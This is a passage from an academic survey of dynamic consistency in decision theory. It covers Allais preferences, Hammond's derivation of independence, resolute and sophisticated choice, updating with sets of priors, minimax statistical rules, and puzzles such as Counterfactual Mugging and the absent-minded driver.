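The sophisticated agent can also have reason to refuse free information. Suppose she has to make a final choice between 2A and 2B before the draw. She would choose 2B. A bystander then offers to let her see the colour of the ball before she chooses. If she accepts and the ball is white, she will take the million. If it is orange, she will get nothing whatever she does. Accepting the offer is therefore equivalent to choosing 2A. She prefers 2B, so she refuses the offer.

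Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, shows that this happens for any violation of independence. If an agent prefers one lottery to another but reverses her preference when each is mixed with the same third lottery, she can face a choice like this one, where she strictly prefers not to know whether she will get the third lottery. This result is a converse of Good's theorem that free information never harms an expected-utility maximizer. If an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and she never declines free information, she must satisfy independence and so maximize expected utility.

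The proof of Good's theorem fails for a sophisticated agent with Allais preferences, because looking first removes one of her plans. She can commit to the gamble before looking, but she will not choose it after seeing a white ball.

Wakker considers the objection that people often have good reasons to avoid information, such as fear of bad news, the effort of taking it in, or a wish to avoid responsibility. Wakker replies that these reasons should be included in the description of the problem. The argument assumes that the information changes only the agent's credences. A referee objected that the argument is circular because it presupposes dynamic consistency. Wakker denies this because the agent only has to foresee that she will take the million and have no way to decide otherwise in advance. She doesn't have to approve of that choice beforehand.

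The argument assumes separability, as Machina later pointed out. A resolute agent could look at the ball, see that it is white and gamble anyway, so the information would not harm her. Buchak accepts information aversion for some agents, arguing in a 2010 paper on evidence-gathering that if certain kinds of risk aversion are rational, it can be rational to decline free evidence. Wakker instead takes the refusal to look as a reason to keep independence. Wakker concedes that this defence of independence may look circular, since one can always answer an apparent counterexample by saying that the information changed something else, and suggests reading it as a proposal about how to set up decision theory.

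### Hammond's derivation of independence

The economist Peter Hammond made a more general case. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), Hammond derives independence from conditions on how an agent behaves in decision trees. The starting point is a rule that specifies, for every choice node of every finite tree, which options are acceptable. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, states the conditions for trees with known probabilities:

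- The rule covers every logically possible finite tree, including purely hypothetical ones.
- At any node, the rule recommends the same options as it would if the rest of the tree were a separate problem.
- If the same lotteries over final outcomes are achievable in two trees, the rule leads to the same ones in both.

Hammond calls the second condition "consistency", though it amounts to separability, and the third "consequentialism". The third combines Reduction with the requirement that it make no difference whether the agent settles on a plan all at once or chooses at each node. This requirement is what rules out a gap between the best plan and later choices.

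To derive independence, suppose that the agent prefers A to B and faces a tree like Raiffa's, in which she reaches a choice between A and B with probability p and otherwise gets Q. By the second condition, she chooses A at that node, as she would if it were the whole problem, so her behaviour in this tree gives A with probability p and Q otherwise. Now suppose that she instead chooses directly between this mixture and the corresponding mixture with B, before any chance event. The same two lotteries are achievable as in the tree, so by the third condition she must choose the mixture with A. Because the rule covers all trees, the argument works for every p above zero and every Q.

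Hammond also derives a complete and transitive ranking, which most theories of choice assume. One step in the proof shows that if x is the only acceptable choice from x and y, then y remains unacceptable when z is also available. In a tree where the agent can take z at once or move on to a choice between x and y, she never ends up with y, because she will choose x if she moves on. The third condition then excludes y from every other problem with the same three options, including a direct choice among them.

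The three conditions do not quite imply expected utility. They allow an agent to care first about the probability of her favourite outcome and to consider the probability of her second favourite only to break ties. No utility function represents these preferences, because no increase in the chance of the second outcome makes up for any loss in the chance of the first. A fourth condition, that acceptable behaviour vary continuously with the probabilities, rules out such preferences and, together with the other three, yields expected utility.

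Etchart-Vincent restates the result to show what one would have to reject. If an agent has a complete, transitive and continuous ranking, reduces compound lotteries to simple ones and satisfies separability, then she is dynamically consistent if and only if she satisfies independence. Anyone who makes the Allais choices must therefore give up dynamic consistency, separability or Reduction. Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, criticizes Hammond's argument but offers a Dutch-book-style argument that the agent can suffer a sure loss over time. The naive agent's dealings with the trader are an example. Steele notes that some theorists deny that sure losses are important.

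Some responses avoid choosing among the three types. *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) studies an agent who evaluates a compound lottery stage by stage and prefers all her uncertainty to be resolved at once. She rejects Reduction, so she treats the tree with the urn and the one-off choice between 2A and 2B as different problems. Experiments suggest that people are more averse to risk when they see it resolved gradually. Hill argues that dynamic consistency, separability and departures from expected utility are compatible once dynamic consistency concerns only the contingencies that the agent has in view.

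### Risks that did not materialize

The economist Mark Machina replies, in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), by giving up separability. He asks why an agent whose preferences are not separable across events when she plans should start treating them as separable halfway through the tree. After the white ball, she has already run an 89% risk of getting nothing, and Machina thinks the risk she has borne is still relevant. She should keep evaluating the million and the gamble as parts of the lotteries she started with. At 9.05 she therefore compares 2A with 2B, just as she did at 8.55, and still prefers to gamble.

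Machina illustrates the point with a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. If the coin favoured Benjamin and she considered only what could still happen, she would face her original problem again and would prefer another toss to giving him the treat. Most people would think that she should give it to Benjamin because Abigail has had her chance, a reason that depends on an outcome that is no longer possible.

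Hammond would describe the outcomes more finely. Benjamin getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Benjamin getting it because his mother chose him. If she values the first more highly, she can maximize expected utility and satisfy separability, and will not want to toss again. Someone with Allais preferences might similarly say that ending with nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is worse than ending with nothing after a gamble they were unlikely to win. Once the outcomes include that difference, the table no longer shows a violation of independence.

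This defence makes the theory hard to refute. Hammond admits that if everything an agent cares about can count as part of a consequence, the principle that only consequences matter becomes a tautology. The principle has content only once someone specifies the relevant consequences, and Hammond would prefer to debate what those are. Machina's example of the mother is persuasive partly because fairness is worth caring about. It is less clear that the person at the urn has a comparable reason. At 9.05 she holds a white ball and can have the million by asking for it. If she gambles because she might have drawn an orange ball, one can fairly ask what that possibility now adds to either option.

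### Can it be rational to be resolute?

The philosopher Edward McClennen also gives up separability. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he divides Hammond's argument into conditions much like those above and defends the resolute agent, who treats her initial evaluation as settling what she will do later. Lotito regards McClennen's resolute agent and Machina's agent as the same kind, because they behave alike in every tree.

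Their preferences may differ, however, and this affects whether they are dynamically consistent in Siniscalchi's sense. Machina's agent still prefers the gamble at 9.05, so she is dynamically consistent. On Lotito's description, a resolute agent may have to choose an option she likes less when the time comes. Such an agent carries out her plan, but her preferences at 9.05 conflict with those at 8.55, so she isn't dynamically consistent.

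It also exposes her to the objection that, in taking the gamble, she seems to choose what she herself considers worse. She prefers the million, she can have it, and nothing she does can now affect what happens after an orange ball. One might reply that, all things considered, she doesn't prefer the million, because the plan gives her a reason to gamble. But then her preferences over A and B depend on her history, which makes her the same as Machina's agent. Hammond also rejects this version, arguing that an earlier recommendation has no force once the agent reaches the node, unless she cares about having made a resolution. If she does care, then keeping or breaking it is part of the outcome, and the tree should include it.

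McClennen's positive argument is that resolute agents get better outcomes. Verbeek's *Justifying Rational Choice* presents a simple version without chance events. An agent can take B now or go on to a later choice between A and C. When she considers all three, she ranks A first, B second and C last, but once B is no longer available she prefers C to A. A naive agent goes on, intending to take A, but ends up with C. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes B. A resolute agent goes on and takes A, the option all three agents initially ranked first. If the purpose of rational choice is to get what one wants, the resolute agent seems the most rational.

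Verbeek thinks this argument is too hasty, and cites the philosopher David Velleman's objection that choosing a planning procedure because it gives good results is itself a practical choice, and so should conform to the correct procedure. The argument therefore assumes the kind of standard it was supposed to justify. Verbeek concludes that good results are neither necessary nor sufficient to make a procedure rational, and that any of the three procedures can be acceptable in some circumstances.

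The argument also measures success by the agent's initial ranking. The resolute agent does worse than the naive one, who gets C, when judged by the preferences she has at the second choice. In the urn problem, the resolute agent who sees a white ball gives up a certain million for a gamble that she might rank lower. McClennen needs a reason to give the earlier ranking priority, and the plan's success by that same ranking is not such a reason. The trader's case provides a better argument, because the naive agent there loses money whatever happens and so has reason to regret her trades from every point of view. But this is an argument only against naive choice, since a sophisticated agent also avoids the loss.

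Another difficulty is that, in some cases, the agent may be unable to be resolute. Hammond's early example, which Lotito describes, is a person who would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop. If she starts, she will become addicted and no longer want to stop, so resolving to stop may be useless. In the urn case, the agent only has to say "gamble" instead of "million", so the dispute is only about whether resoluteness is rational.

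### Sophistication and the ordering axiom

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld raised a further difficulty for sophisticated agents who violate independence. *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”* (Seidenfeld 1988) compares giving up that axiom with giving up the assumption that an agent can rank all her options. Seidenfeld objects that replacing one option with another should not affect whether a plan is acceptable now if the agent will regard the two as equally good when she reaches a later node.

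The agent with the risk weights above violates this requirement. After a white ball, she would be indifferent between the gamble and a certain sum slightly below a million, whose utility for her is 98.06. Suppose that before the draw she can either take 2A, which she values at 6.105, or enter a tree that gives her the gamble if the ball is white. She values the tree at 6.215, so she enters. If the certain sum replaces the gamble, the tree's value falls to 0.06105 × 98.06, or about 5.99, so she takes 2A instead. The substitution changes her initial decision, even though she would be indifferent to it at the later node.

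Whether this is incoherent depends again on how much authority her later preferences have. In advance she is not indifferent between the two trees, and someone who rejects independence has no obvious reason to defer to her later indifference. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defended sophisticated agents against Seidenfeld's criticism. McClennen would deny that her indifference between the two prizes in isolation determines how she should compare them after a white ball is drawn.

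Seidenfeld concludes that it is better to give up ordering than independence. According to an *Editors Note* on the exchange, he argues that dropping independence leads to a sequential incoherence that the philosopher Isaac Levi's proposal for dropping ordering avoids. Levi allows an agent to leave two options unranked. This differs from indifference, because adding a dollar to one of two unranked options need not make it better than the other. A requirement about exchanging equally good options therefore doesn't apply to unranked options. Levi's approach gives no support to someone who definitely prefers 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A.

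Rabinowicz also proposed a policy of "wise choice" that lies between sophistication and resoluteness. Part of the background is the idea, which Verbeek attributes to Rabinowicz, that a plan is "performable" if the agent will have no reason to deviate from it once she has started. A sophisticated agent considers only performable plans. Verbeek observes that in the example with A, B and C, the plan that leads to A is unperformable only because the agent is committed to separability. An intermediate policy can be resolute in some trees and sophisticated in others, but at Raiffa's urn there is no intermediate act. The agent either gambles although she would take the million outright, which violates separability, or takes the million and accepts the disadvantages of sophistication.

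The positions differ as follows. The second column gives the agent's choice after a white ball, assuming that she prefers the million outright.

| Position | Choice | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Naive agent | Million, contrary to plan | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated agent | Million, as she foresaw | The best plan available in advance; it doesn't matter to her later choice |
| Machina | Gamble, which she still prefers | Separability |
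| McClennen | Gamble, as she resolved | Separability |
| Dillenberger | Million | Reduction |
| Hammond, Wakker | Million, as planned | The Allais preferences |
| Seidenfeld, Levi | Depends on her ranking | Complete ordering |

Theorists differ on whether the sophisticated agent is dynamically consistent. Lotito says she is, because she does what she decided to do, but that she violates Reduction because she treats the tree and the one-off choice differently. Etchart-Vincent says she is not, because the plan she adopts isn't the one she considers best. Her preferences are also inconsistent on Siniscalchi's definition, because before the draw she prefers to take the gamble if the ball is white, but once a white ball is drawn she does not. Buchak's theory, which gives up independence, does not by itself determine whether an agent facing the urn should be naive, sophisticated or resolute.

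### What people do

A single choice after a white ball is not enough to distinguish the three types. Naive and sophisticated agents both take the million, and a person who gambles may be resolute or may just like the gamble. An experimenter would also need to know the plan she made beforehand, but as Etchart-Vincent notes, nobody can observe a plan that exists only in someone's mind. One solution is to also give the subject a version of the problem in which she must commit at the start, and compare her choices in the two versions.

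Another way to tell the types apart is to ask the agent what the problem is worth to her before it begins. In the urn example, naive and resolute agents expect to carry out the best plan, so they would value the tree at 6.215, while a sophisticated agent would value it at 6.105. These valuations, combined with the agents' later choices, distinguish all three types. Hey and Lotito (2009), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, recorded both decisions and evaluations in an experiment. They classified most subjects as naive or resolute and very few as sophisticated. Slightly more were naive than resolute.

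If this is right, few people respond to their own inconsistency as economic models of forward-looking agents often assume. The classification depends on inferring both a person's preferences and her way of handling the tree from her answers, so it is less direct than watching someone break a plan. The large resolute group is also hard to reconcile with the null result of Cubitt and colleagues. If many people were resolute in the way Machina and McClennen describe, a risk they had already survived should affect at least some of their choices, though a comparison of groups could have missed this.

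In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) tested dynamic consistency and separability on the same people. Subjects made choices before and after receiving a signal, using a variation on the economist Daniel Ellsberg's three-colour urn. Most of those who were neutral about unknown probabilities satisfied both principles and behaved like expected-utility maximizers who update by Bayes' rule. Most of those averse to unknown probabilities violated at least one principle. They were more likely to satisfy separability than dynamic consistency, so they tended to judge their options afresh after the signal even when this conflicted with their earlier choice. Machina and McClennen recommend the opposite, although these subjects were averse to unknown probabilities and Raiffa's urn has only known ones.

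## Updating with a set of probabilities

An agent who dislikes unknown probabilities may not have a single prior. Suppose she draws a ball at random from an urn with 90 balls, 30 of them amber and the rest blue or green in an unknown proportion. Her credence in amber is 1/3, but she has no basis for choosing any particular credence in blue between 0 and 2/3. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity and often represent it with a set of priors, one for each assignment of credences she can't rule out.

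Statisticians use sets of priors because some features of a model do not affect the data. No amount of data will settle those features, so the results of an analysis with one prior can depend heavily on what that prior assumes about them. A robust Bayesian analysis considers every prior that seems reasonable. A set can also represent a group whose members have different credences, such as the climate scientists advising a government in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* by Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020).

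With several priors, an act has several expected utilities. The best-known decision rule is the worst-case rule, which assigns each act its lowest expected utility under any prior in the set and selects the act with the highest value. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989. Statisticians, following Abraham Wald, usually work with losses and call it minimax, because it minimizes the maximum expected loss. When the agent learns something, it usually conditionalizes each prior separately and applies the same rule to the resulting set of posteriors.

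### A plan that fails whatever she observes

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives an example of how such an agent can abandon her plan. She has to predict whether a variable Y is 0 or 1, and loses 1 if she is wrong and nothing if she is right. She knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. Before predicting, she will observe another variable X, also 0 or 1, but she has no idea how X and Y are related. Her set therefore contains every joint distribution of X and Y that gives Y = 1 a probability of 2/3.

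Before she observes X, her best rule is to predict 1 whatever X turns out to be. This rule has an expected loss of 1/3 under every prior in the set. No rule has a lower worst-case expected loss, because X and Y are independent under one of the priors, and under that prior every rule has an expected loss of at least 1/3.

Suppose she observes X = 0 and conditionalizes each of her priors. Her set then contains every credence in Y = 1 from 0 to 1. If she predicts 1 with probability r, her expected loss is 1 − r if Y is sure to be 1 and r if Y is sure to be 0. The larger of these is smallest when r is 1/2, so she tosses a fair coin and has an expected loss of 1/2. She would do the same after observing X = 1, so she can foresee before she looks that she will abandon her plan whatever she observes.

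### Dilation

Before the observation, all her priors give Y = 1 a probability of 2/3. Afterwards, her credences in it range from 0 to 1. This is an example of dilation, in which the range of credences in an event widens after every possible observation. Grünwald and Halpern cite a simpler case from the statistician Peter Walley, in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Beforehand, the agent's credence that the second toss will land heads is 1/2. Once she has seen the first toss, her credences range from 0 to 1, whichever way it landed.

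Dilation can be reasonable, since the agent doesn't know what the first toss indicates about the second, but it causes trouble when combined with the worst-case rule. In the prediction problem, the worst priors for predicting Y = 1 after X = 0 are those under which Y is always 0 when X is 0, and likewise for X = 1. No prior in the set makes Y always 0 in both cases, because Y would then never be 1. When the agent plans, any prior that makes her prediction likely to fail after one observation must make it likely to succeed after the other. Once she has observed X, she ignores the other case, so the likely success there no longer offsets the likely failure.

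More generally, suppose her plan assigns act aₓ to observation x, and let L(aₓ | x, P) be the expected loss of that act when she conditionalizes prior P on x. The worst-case loss of the plan is

max over P of Σₓ P(x) × L(aₓ | x, P).

Minimizing each term of the sum separately works if she has only one prior, but it may not work with a set of priors, because she then minimizes the maximum of the whole sum, and the prior that maximizes the sum need not maximize each term.

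Reversals can also happen without dilation. In Siniscalchi's version of the urn problem, the agent learns whether the ball is green, and if it isn't, she bets on amber or blue. She gets 1 unit of utility if the ball is green or if her bet is correct.

| Plan | Amber | Blue | Green | Worst case in advance | Worst case after "not green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on amber | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
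| Bet on blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |

She plans to bet on blue, because that bet and the payment for green together give her a known 2/3 chance of winning. When she learns that the ball isn't green, her credence in amber ranges from 1/3 to 1, so she bets on amber. This isn't dilation, because all her credences would become precise if she learned that the ball was green. If a green ball paid nothing, she would plan to bet on amber from the start. Her preference between the two plans therefore depends on what green pays, which is the same under both plans, and this violates the sure-thing principle.

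Leonid Hurwicz proposed valuing an act by a weighted average of its worst and best cases. Giang (2012) notes in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* that this criterion, like the worst-case rule, is dynamically inconsistent.

Grünwald and Halpern argue that the two answers to the prediction problem are solutions to different games. In one game, a bookie who wants the agent to lose picks a prior from the agent's set before either of them observes X. The agent's best strategy is to predict 1, and it remains best after she sees X. In the other game, the bookie picks the prior after seeing X, and the agent's best strategy is to toss a coin, both before and after she sees X. On this view, there is no real inconsistency as long as the agent knows which game she is playing.

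They acknowledge that most agents don't face a bookie. Without one, the first game seems the better model, because the relation between X and Y doesn't depend on which value of X she sees. But her reason for predicting 1 after X = 0 is that any prior that makes this prediction bad would have made it good after X = 1. That reason depends on the case X = 1, which can no longer happen, so she has to give up separability.

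### Rectangular sets

An agent can keep both the worst-case rule and separability if her set of priors has the right structure. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003) proved that worst-case preferences with prior-by-prior updating are dynamically consistent if and only if the set is "rectangular". Suppose the agent will learn exactly one of E₁, …, Eₙ, and assume for simplicity that each has positive probability under all her priors. Choose any priors P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ from her set, with repeats allowed. Take the probabilities of the Eᵢ from P₀, and the credences given each Eᵢ from Pᵢ:

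Q(A) = Σᵢ P₀(Eᵢ) × Pᵢ(A | Eᵢ).

The set is rectangular if it contains every Q that one can build this way. The collection of all such Q is the set's rectangular hull.

With a rectangular set, the worst case for a plan can combine the worst probabilities for the Eᵢ with the worst credences given each of them. The plan's worst-case loss is therefore

max over P₀ of Σᵢ P₀(Eᵢ) × [max over Pᵢ of L(aᵢ | Eᵢ, Pᵢ)].

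Each act now appears only in its own bracket. Replacing it with an act that has a better worst case after Eᵢ can't increase the total, so the agent can fold back the tree as an expected-utility maximizer does. Grünwald and Halpern also show that rectangularity isn't necessary for avoiding such reversals, since for some sets that aren't rectangular, the rules that are best after each observation are still always among the best in advance.

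The set in the prediction problem isn't rectangular. One of its priors gives X = 0 a probability of 1/3 and makes Y always equal to X. Another gives X = 1 a probability of 1/3 and makes Y always differ from X. Both give Y = 1 a probability of 2/3. Combining the first prior's probabilities for X and its credences given X = 0 with the second prior's credences given X = 1 produces a prior that makes Y = 0 certain, which isn't in the set. The set's rectangular hull contains every joint distribution of X and Y.

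The agent could become consistent by adopting the hull as her set of priors. But she would then ignore the one thing she knows, that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. She would plan from the start to toss a coin, with an expected loss of 1/2. Alternatively, she could shrink her set by assuming that X and Y are independent. The smaller set is rectangular, and she would predict 1 throughout, but she has no evidence for the assumption.

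Bastianello and colleagues defend enlarging the set. They interpret the new priors as additional experts, whose opinions combine those of the original experts. The hull is the largest set that adds no new opinions about which Eᵢ will occur or about what to believe given any Eᵢ. In the urn problem, an agent who adopts the hull plans to bet on amber and then does so.

The enlarged set has a stranger effect when she must choose in advance between a bet that pays only if the ball is amber and one that pays if it is blue or green. She knows the first wins with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. But the hull includes a prior under which the ball is certain to be amber, so the second bet has a worst case of 0 and she chooses the first. Bastianello and colleagues accept this choice as reflecting the ambiguity that the coming information creates. They also quote Ghirardato and two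 coauthors, who think dynamic consistency is compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity doesn't affect. This view seems more plausible. She would choose the second bet if nobody were going to tell her whether the ball was green, and an announcement she hasn't heard yet is no reason to disregard how many amber balls there are.

### Keeping the original set

Hanany and Klibanoff instead keep the original set of priors and change the way the agent updates it. Their rules select the posteriors so that the plan that was best in advance remains best. In the prediction problem, for example, she could update only the prior under which X and Y are independent. Her credence in Y = 1 would then stay at 2/3, so she would predict 1 as planned.

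This way of updating gives up separability. After learning that the ball isn't green, the agent at the urn must prefer to bet on blue if a green ball would have paid 1, and on amber if it would have paid nothing. Her evidence and remaining options are the same in both cases, so her posteriors must depend on a prize she can no longer win.

An agent who keeps prior-by-prior updating and separability can still plan around her future choices, as sophisticated agents do. Siniscalchi's version of the urn problem adds a safe option, which the agent must take or refuse before learning anything. It pays 1/2 if the ball is amber or blue and 1 if it is green, so its worst-case value is 1/2. Refusing it and then betting on blue would be worth 2/3, but she knows she would bet on amber instead, which is worth only 1/3. She therefore takes the safe option.

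Economists often describe such an agent as playing a game against her later selves, but Siniscalchi shows that we can infer what she expects to choose later from her present preferences over decision trees alone. She prefers a tree in which she can later bet only on blue to one in which she can bet only on amber. Yet she values a tree that offers both bets no more highly than the tree with amber alone, which implies that she expects to choose amber. The same foresight gives her a reason to avoid free information in the prediction problem. She expects to lose 1/2 if she sees X and 1/3 if she predicts without seeing it, so she would give up as much as 1/6 to avoid looking.

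### Unanimity among the priors

All these difficulties arise because the worst-case rule ranks every pair of acts, even when the agent's priors disagree about them. Truman Bewley proposed a more cautious rule. Under this rule, the agent prefers f to g only if f has at least as high an expected utility under every prior in the set. If the priors disagree, she leaves f and g unranked.

Prior-by-prior updating is dynamically consistent for these incomplete preferences. The argument for a single prior applies to each prior in the set, so fEg is at least as good as g under every prior before learning E exactly when f is at least as good as g under every posterior after learning E. According to Bastianello and colleagues, Ghirardato and coauthors proved that such preferences satisfy both dynamic consistency and separability exactly when they are updated prior by prior.

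However, this guarantee only covers plans that differ in a single branch. In the prediction problem, always predicting 1 has a lower expected loss than always tossing a coin under every prior, 1/3 against 1/2. After either observation, the posteriors disagree about which is better, so the agent may do either. If she would toss a coin in both cases, her plan is worse than always predicting 1 under every one of her priors. Observing X removes her preference for predicting 1 without reversing it.

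She also has to choose when her priors disagree. If she falls back on the worst-case rule in those cases, as in the policy Bastianello and colleagues study, the reversals return.

### Statistical decisions

Many statisticians use minimax rules without specifying any priors, which amounts to allowing all of them. If the data were possible in every state of the world, conditionalizing every prior leaves this set unchanged, so the statistician learns nothing. In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) therefore use a different method to examine what such rules prescribe after the data arrive. They treat the problem as a game in which Nature chooses a prior to make the statistician do as badly as possible. Nature's equilibrium choice is a "least favorable prior", and the minimax rule maximizes expected utility relative to it. The rule's prescriptions therefore remain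 optimal when one conditionalizes that prior on the data. To judge whether a statistician would want to follow the rule after seeing the data, one can ask whether the resulting posterior is reasonable.

Their main example, which comes from Jörg Stoye, uses minimax regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best result that someone who knew the true state could have achieved. A trial assigns each patient to an old or a new treatment by tossing a coin. The minimax-regret rule adds the successes under the new treatment to the failures under the old one, and recommends the new treatment if the total is more than half the number of patients. Suppose 550 of 1,000 patients recover on the old treatment and 99 of 100 recover on the new one. The total is 450 + 99 = 549, just below half of 1,100, so the rule recommends the old treatment. Every least favorable prior is certain that the two recovery rates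 differ by about 0.023, although the observed difference is 0.44 with a standard error of about 0.02.

The example is extreme, since coin tosses would practically never divide 1,100 patients so unevenly. Lim and Park also apply the rule to an experiment in Saudi Arabia. The experimenters told some men how many other men supported women working outside the home, and recorded which men signed their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of 30 informed men did so, compared with 1 of 16 uninformed men. A one-sided test at the 5% level favours giving men the information, but the minimax-regret rule does not. Such conflicts occurred in only 3 of 18,291 overlapping subgroups at that level. More often, the rule recommended giving the information where its estimated effect was negative (552 subgroups) or withholding it where the estimate was positive (994).

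To avoid these problems, Lim and Park propose choosing the rule δ that minimizes

Σ_z μ(z) × [max over π in Q_z of the expected loss of δ(z) under π].

Here μ(z) is the statistician's credence that the data will be z, and Q_z is the set of credences about the state of the world that she will use after observing z. A second version replaces loss with regret. Both versions follow from axioms, including a form of separability across possible data. The statistician can base Q_z on a confidence interval and needs no prior over states. If she does this in the treatment problem and minimizes regret, she recommends the new treatment whenever its estimated effect is positive.

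The criterion is dynamically consistent by construction, because each act appears in only one term of the sum. If she is free to choose any rule, μ doesn't affect what she does after any data she thought possible, so she may as well wait for the data before deciding. The criterion also places no condition on how Q_z relates to z, so she can satisfy it while drawing poor conclusions from the data.

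*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) examines a special case of the criterion, the worst-case rule with prior-by-prior updating, and assumes that all the priors assign the same probabilities to the data. Under that assumption, applying the worst-case rule after the data arrive is equivalent to applying it in advance to the rectangular hull of the set of priors, which can include priors the agent had excluded.

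An official is considering a policy that another region has studied. The policy's effect there is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in her own region is within 1 of that. She also believes that the expected effect in her region is zero, so approving the policy whatever the study finds has an expected loss of 0 under every prior in her set. The study will reveal the other region's effect exactly. If it is −2, the worst expected effect in her region is −3, a loss of 3. If it is 2, the worst is 1, a gain of 1. Averaging these two worst cases makes the expected loss from approving now appear to be 1. But no prior in her set includes both worst cases, because together they imply an expected effect of −1 in her region instead of zero.

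Lim calls the condition that excludes such cases "Aumann plausibility". We can choose one posterior for each possible result and average them, weighting each by the probability of its result. The condition requires that the averages from all such choices make up exactly the original set of priors. With a single prior, this is the familiar fact that the expected posterior equals the prior. Lim proves that a set satisfies the condition only if the priors agree about everything the data could help to settle and the agent's possible opinions about the rest combine freely. The official's set would satisfy it if she did not believe that the expected effect is zero, because that belief ties her opinions about the two cases together.

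Lim concludes that statisticians should apply the worst-case rule after seeing the data only if their priors have this structure, and uses the rule that is best in advance as the benchmark. Even then the two rules can disagree, because the worst case for the unsettled features may vary with the data, but Lim regards this as legitimate caution. The prediction problem falls outside Lim's assumptions, since the agent's priors disagree about X, but it has the same defect. The coin toss is optimal only relative to a set that includes priors under which the probability of Y = 1 isn't 2/3.

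## When a conditionalizing agent would gain by binding herself

An agent with a single prior who maximizes expected utility and conditionalizes avoids these reversals, but only while the theorem's assumptions hold. The proof assumes that what she would do after one result makes no difference to what happens after another, that she keeps track of what she has learned, and that she has only finitely many choices to make. If any of these assumptions fails, she may foresee that she will depart from a plan she now prefers, and she would then gain by binding herself to it.

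### When others respond to her policy

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000 only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. The agent knows that Omega is honest and predicts reliably, and that she will never meet it again. We assume that her utility is linear in dollars.

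Before the toss, the plan to pay is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, and the plan to refuse is worth nothing. If the coin lands tails and she conditionalizes on that, paying costs her 100 and brings her nothing, so she refuses. The same conflict can arise when Omega is fallible. If its prediction is correct with probability q, whether she would pay or refuse, the plan to pay is worth 5,000q − 50 before the toss and the plan to refuse is worth 5,000(1 − q), so paying is the better plan whenever q is above 0.505.

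The theorem applies when comparing plans that have the same outcomes outside the event the agent learns. The plans to pay and to refuse have different outcomes after heads, because Omega makes the prize depend on what she would do after tails. Paying after tails therefore contributes to both terms of the advance calculation, −50 through the payment and 5,000 through the prize. Once she has seen tails, she considers only the payment.

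If the agent knew about the offer before the coin toss, she could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused to pay Omega, and would then pay to avoid the larger loss. In Nesov's version, she first hears of the offer after the coin has landed, so she has had no chance to bind herself or even make a plan. The question is whether she should act on the plan she would have made.

A reader of Nesov's post compared this to a case where a friend buys a $100 ticket on your behalf while you are out. The ticket has an even chance of winning $10,000, but it loses, and your friend asks for the $100. Another reader thought you would owe it. A third replied that repaying your friend is an investment because you have a continuing relationship with him, whereas paying Omega is not.

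Derek Parfit described a related case, now known as Parfit's hitchhiker, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An agent is stranded in a desert. A driver offers to take her to town if she will pay on arrival, and can tell whether she would keep a promise to do so. Suppose the rescue is worth 10,000 to her and the driver wants 100. The plan to pay is worth 9,900 and the plan to refuse is worth 0, since the driver would leave her there. But once she is in town she gains nothing by paying, so an agent who considers only the consequences of paying will refuse, and the driver, foreseeing this, will leave her in the desert.

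The hitchhiker's case violates the assumption that each result has the same probability whichever plan she adopts. Her chance of reaching the town depends on what she would do there, whereas the chance of tails in Omega's coin toss is 1/2 whatever she would do. Every hitchhiker who pays has also been rescued and is better off than if the driver had left her behind, while everyone who pays Omega has lost $100 and received nothing.

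An agent's evidence can also depend on what she is about to do. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a betting example due to Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win. Suppose she is an evidential decision theorist, who evaluates each act by her credences conditional on her doing it. Whether she hears that she will win or that she will lose, she prefers to bet on the Red Sox, because that bet wins more and loses less. She therefore always backs the Red Sox, with an expected loss of 70 cents. Before the announcement, she would have bound herself to back the Yankees, with an expected gain of 70 cents. A causal decision theorist, who considers only what her act would bring about,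 ignores the announcement and backs the Yankees.

### When she cannot tell which choice she faces

Forgetting can also give an agent a reason to bind herself. If she knows that a coin landed heads and expects to forget this before she can bet on it, she would like to commit now to betting on heads. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997) describes a stranger case, in which the agent forgets whether she has already made the choice she now faces.

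A driver in a bar is planning her trip home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to her. The second leads home and is worth 4. If she passes both, she will spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. When she reaches an exit, she can't tell which one it is or remember whether she has already passed one.

She can't plan to do different things at the two exits. If she plans to exit she gets 0, and if she plans to continue she gets 1. She can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If she continues with probability p at each exit, she gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

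4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, so the best value of p is 2/3, which makes the plan worth 4/3.

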